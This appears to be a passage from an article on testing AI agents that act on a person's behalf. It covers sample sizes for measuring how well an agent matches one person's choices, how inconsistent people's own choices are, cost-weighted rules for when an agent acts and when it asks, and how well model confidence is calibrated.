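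Two poor scores don't prove that prediction is impossible, though they might have led a tester to conclude that the histories were useless. After fine-tuning on data from 3,247 other users, the same language model got 76% right for people it had never seen. Some of the improvement may have come from learning which comments readers generally like, so the result doesn't show how much each user's own history contributed.

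### How little one person's record can prove

Suppose an agent's true match rate for the traveller is 74%, the average for Claude in Ellis and Huang's experiment when it had past choices. With 13 held-out choices, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{13}} \approx 0.12$$

or 12 percentage points. If the agent gets 10 of the 13 right, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 92%. An agent that knew nothing about the traveller and was right 65% of the time would do at least that well in 28% of such tests, assuming equally hard questions.

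Comparing two agents takes even more data, because only the questions on which they disagree can separate them. If they disagree on a quarter of questions and one is 3 points better, estimating the difference to within 3 points with 95% confidence requires

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times (0.25 - 0.03^2)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}060$$

questions. Someone who flies four times a year would need about 265 years to supply them, but 82 people answering 13 questions each could do it in an afternoon. Being reasonably sure of detecting a 3-point difference, with an 80% chance of a significant result, would take about twice as many.

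So researchers have to validate a method across many people before anyone relies on it for one person. The traveller's own test can catch an obvious failure, such as 3 right answers out of 13, but it can't show that one good agent is slightly better than another.

A company can combine an agent's accuracy across customers with its accuracy for one customer. Suppose the agent averages 74% accuracy across customers, and its true accuracy varies between them with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If it gets only 7 of the traveller's 13 choices right, or 54%, the best estimate of its true accuracy for that traveller is about 68%, because much of the shortfall is probably bad luck.

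The same caution applies to identifying the people an agent serves worst. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, both agents beat a coin flip for 86% of subjects, and at least one agent failed to do so for the other 14%. If all subjects had been equally predictable, chance should have produced such a failure for at most about 8% (calculated from the published match rates). Some people therefore do seem harder to predict, but 13 questions can't reliably identify them.

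Testing groups is more practical. With 13 choices from each of 20 people who travel with small children, the standard error falls to about 2.7 points, or somewhat more if these people differ a lot.

### People who answer the same question differently

No agent can match every choice of a person who would choose differently if asked again. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked 80 undergraduates ten lottery questions three times each, with other questions in between, and 90% changed at least one answer.

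Subjects changed their answers almost entirely on four hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. Between 39% and 51% of subjects changed their answer to each of these, compared with at most 6% for each of the other six. Even when Agranov and Ortoleva told subjects that each question would appear three times in a row, 71% gave different answers to the same question at least once.

People's inconsistency limits how well Claude could have done in Ellis and Huang's experiment, because four of the five hard questions in their first set came from Agranov and Ortoleva, and the test questions were close variations. Suppose someone answers the same question three times and picks their favourite option with probability *p* each time, independently. Their three answers will not all match with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*). For the four hard questions, this happened about 46% of the time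 on average. If everyone is equally inconsistent, *p* is 81%, so an agent that knew everyone's favourite would match 81% of answers. If instead some people choose at random and the rest always pick their favourite, the same agent would match only 70%.

Claude matched 69% on the hard questions, so it may have been close to the limit or as much as 12 points short of it. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people and slightly different lotteries.

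In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) asked 103 people to choose one lottery from each of 37 pairs, four times per pair. Of these people, 97% were inconsistent at least once, but people made the same choice all four times in 81% of cases. By the same reasoning, the limit on an agent's match rate would be between 89% and 95%. Most of these pairs were neither as easy nor as hard as those in the earlier study, so a match rate means little unless you know how difficult the questions were.

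The two research groups disagree about why people switch. Agranov and Ortoleva argue that switching is mostly deliberate. Most subjects who switched on consecutive repetitions said they had done so on purpose, often to hedge, and 29% of all subjects paid at least once to have a coin flip decide for them.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise when they can, but they attribute ordinary inconsistency to noise when two options are nearly equal in value. They point out that the hard pairs in the earlier study were also closer in average payoff, differing by at most 7.25 tokens (about 36 cents), compared with at least 15 tokens for the easy pairs. In their own data, people were less consistent the closer they were to indifference. When offered explicit mixtures of two lotteries, people didn't generally choose the proportions in which they had picked those lotteries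 before.

Closeness can't be the whole explanation, though. In one of Agranov and Ortoleva's questions, the two lotteries' average payoffs differed by only half a token, yet 94% of subjects gave the same answer every time. One lottery paid at least as much as the other on every roll of the die, so the better choice was obvious.

The traveller's reason for switching flights affects how much a mismatch with the agent's choice matters. If two flights are nearly as good as each other, picking the wrong one does little harm. But a traveller who switches for variety loses that variety if the agent always books their favourite.

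A tester can allow for a person's inconsistency by asking them some questions twice and comparing the agent's accuracy with how often the person repeats their own answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes two studies that did this with digital twins, which are AI imitations of particular people. In one, the twins matched people's survey answers 86% as well as the people matched their own. In the other, Twin-2K-500, the twins were 71.7% accurate, about 88% of the human benchmark, which implies that people repeated their own answers about 82% of the time.

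That kind of percentage can flatter an agent. On a question with two options, someone who picks their favourite 90% of the time will give the same answer twice in only 82% of cases:

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

An agent that knew which option the person prefers would predict their choice correctly 90% of the time. An agent with 71.7% accuracy therefore achieves only 80% of the accuracy it could have reached, even though its accuracy is 88% of the rate at which the person repeats their own choices.

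### One expensive mistake

Suppose a household tests two agents on 40 held-out purchases.

| Agent's mistakes | Match rate | Cost to the household |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the wrong brand for six groceries, at 50 cents each | 85% | $3 |
| Renews a $600 insurance policy that the household wanted to cancel | 97.5% | $600 |

A test report should give the largest single loss as well as the average. Most shopping records contain few large purchases, so the tester may need to add questions about them. Alternatively, the household could limit the agent to purchases that cost about as much as those in the test.

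### When to act and when to ask

Even a good agent will sometimes be unsure. If *q* is the probability that its pick is right, *L* is what a wrong pick would cost the person and *c* is the cost of interrupting them, the agent should act without asking when

$$(1 - q)L < c$$

Suppose the agent is 90% sure which flight the traveller wants. The traveller would pay $3 to avoid the time and annoyance of an interruption, and $5 to avoid the effort of cancelling a wrong refundable ticket. A wrong nonrefundable ticket would cost them $300.

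| Ticket | Expected loss from buying | Cost of asking | Agent should | Confidence needed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable | $0.50 | $3 | Buy | 40% |
| Nonrefundable | $30 | $3 | Ask | 99% |

A single confidence threshold for buying any ticket, such as 95%, would make the agent check with the traveller unnecessarily about refundable tickets and still buy some nonrefundable ones too readily.

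Buying the wrong refundable ticket costs little only if the traveller notices the mistake before the refund deadline. If they would miss one mistake in five, a wrong ticket costs $64 on average. This raises the expected loss from buying without asking to $6.40, so the agent should ask first. With these numbers, buying without asking makes sense only if the traveller would catch at least 92% of mistakes.

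*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that interfaces from before language models already compared acting, asking and doing nothing by their expected utility. The paper adds that an agent without known authorisation shouldn't take outside actions, though it may ask for permission. For example, an agent shouldn't spend money without permission, even if the expected loss is low.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied a more general version of the rule to language models. Their agent asks a question when

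$$\sum_y P(y)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid y] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)] > c$$

where *y* is a possible answer, *a* a possible action and *U* its utility to the person. The left side is how much the agent expects the answer to improve its decision. The simpler rule assumes that the answer will always reveal the right pick. A vague question is worth less, so an agent that used the simpler rule would ask too often.

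The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks, including recommending one of three flights after seeing five of the user's earlier choices. In 18 of 20 conditions, it did at least as well as every alternative, including agents that asked questions until their stated confidence passed a threshold. They had to tune that threshold separately for each task and each penalty for asking a question. They also chose the penalty and the value of a right answer, whereas a real agent would have to estimate both.

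Some requests burden a person more than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) counts an agent's requests and adds penalties based on how demanding and how justified each one is. By that measure, asking a traveller a yes-or-no question about a layover should draw a smaller penalty than asking them to rank five airlines.

### Whether the agent's confidence is good enough

The rule uses the probability that the agent's pick is right, which language models tend to overestimate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study across a range of tasks, found that models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, as people's does. The narrow ranges in Arcanjo and colleagues' study showed that models can also be overconfident about preferences.

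In the Luxembourgish experiment, Schwager and colleagues measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to its prediction, without asking it to state a figure. Before fine-tuning, the 8B model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 20 points on average, and it was almost as confident when wrong (72%) as when right (75%). A smaller model was less accurate but somewhat better calibrated, so accuracy alone wouldn't have shown which model's confidence was more reliable.

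Stated confidence can be just as uninformative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compared models' confidence in their recommendations with how often the recommended items were in the catalogue. Across 12 combinations of model and catalogue, average confidence ranged only from 67% to 86%, but the share of recommended items that were in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. The models may have been rating how well an item suited the user, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test confidence about preferences. Still, an agent that used those figures to decide whether to buy would have had little warning that an item wasn't in the catalogue.

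Overconfidence matters most for decisions between the two extremes in the ticket example. Suppose changing a wrong ticket costs $25. At a stated confidence of 90%, the expected loss is $2.50, so the agent buys the ticket. But if its picks at that confidence are right only 72% of the time, the expected loss is $7, and it should have asked first.

A company can correct for this by testing the agent on many people's held-out choices and recording how often it is right at each level of confidence. The rule would then use 72% whenever the agent reports 90%. This doesn't help much if the agent is equally confident about its good and bad picks, because the company still can't tell which picks to doubt. Fine-tuning did better in Schwager and colleagues' experiment. It cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.6 points and made the model more confident when it was right (78%) than when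 it was wrong (66%).

Rough probabilities may still be good enough for some decisions. Dong and colleagues' agents relied on the language models' own estimates of what the user wanted, and the method beat or matched nearly all the alternatives. They didn't test whether better-calibrated estimates would have improved the results.

A model can also estimate probabilities well and still choose the wrong action. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities and the severity of each kind of mistake, it reliably chose the best action with reasoning on, but only 87% to 90% of the time with reasoning off. Ordinary software can easily multiply probability by severity, so the operator can use it for that step instead of the language model.

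A rough probability is enough for the traveller's two tickets. The agent can buy the refundable one if tests on many similar travellers and trips show that it picks the right flight well over 40% of the time, and if the traveller reads their confirmations. The nonrefundable one requires 99%, so the agent should ask first.
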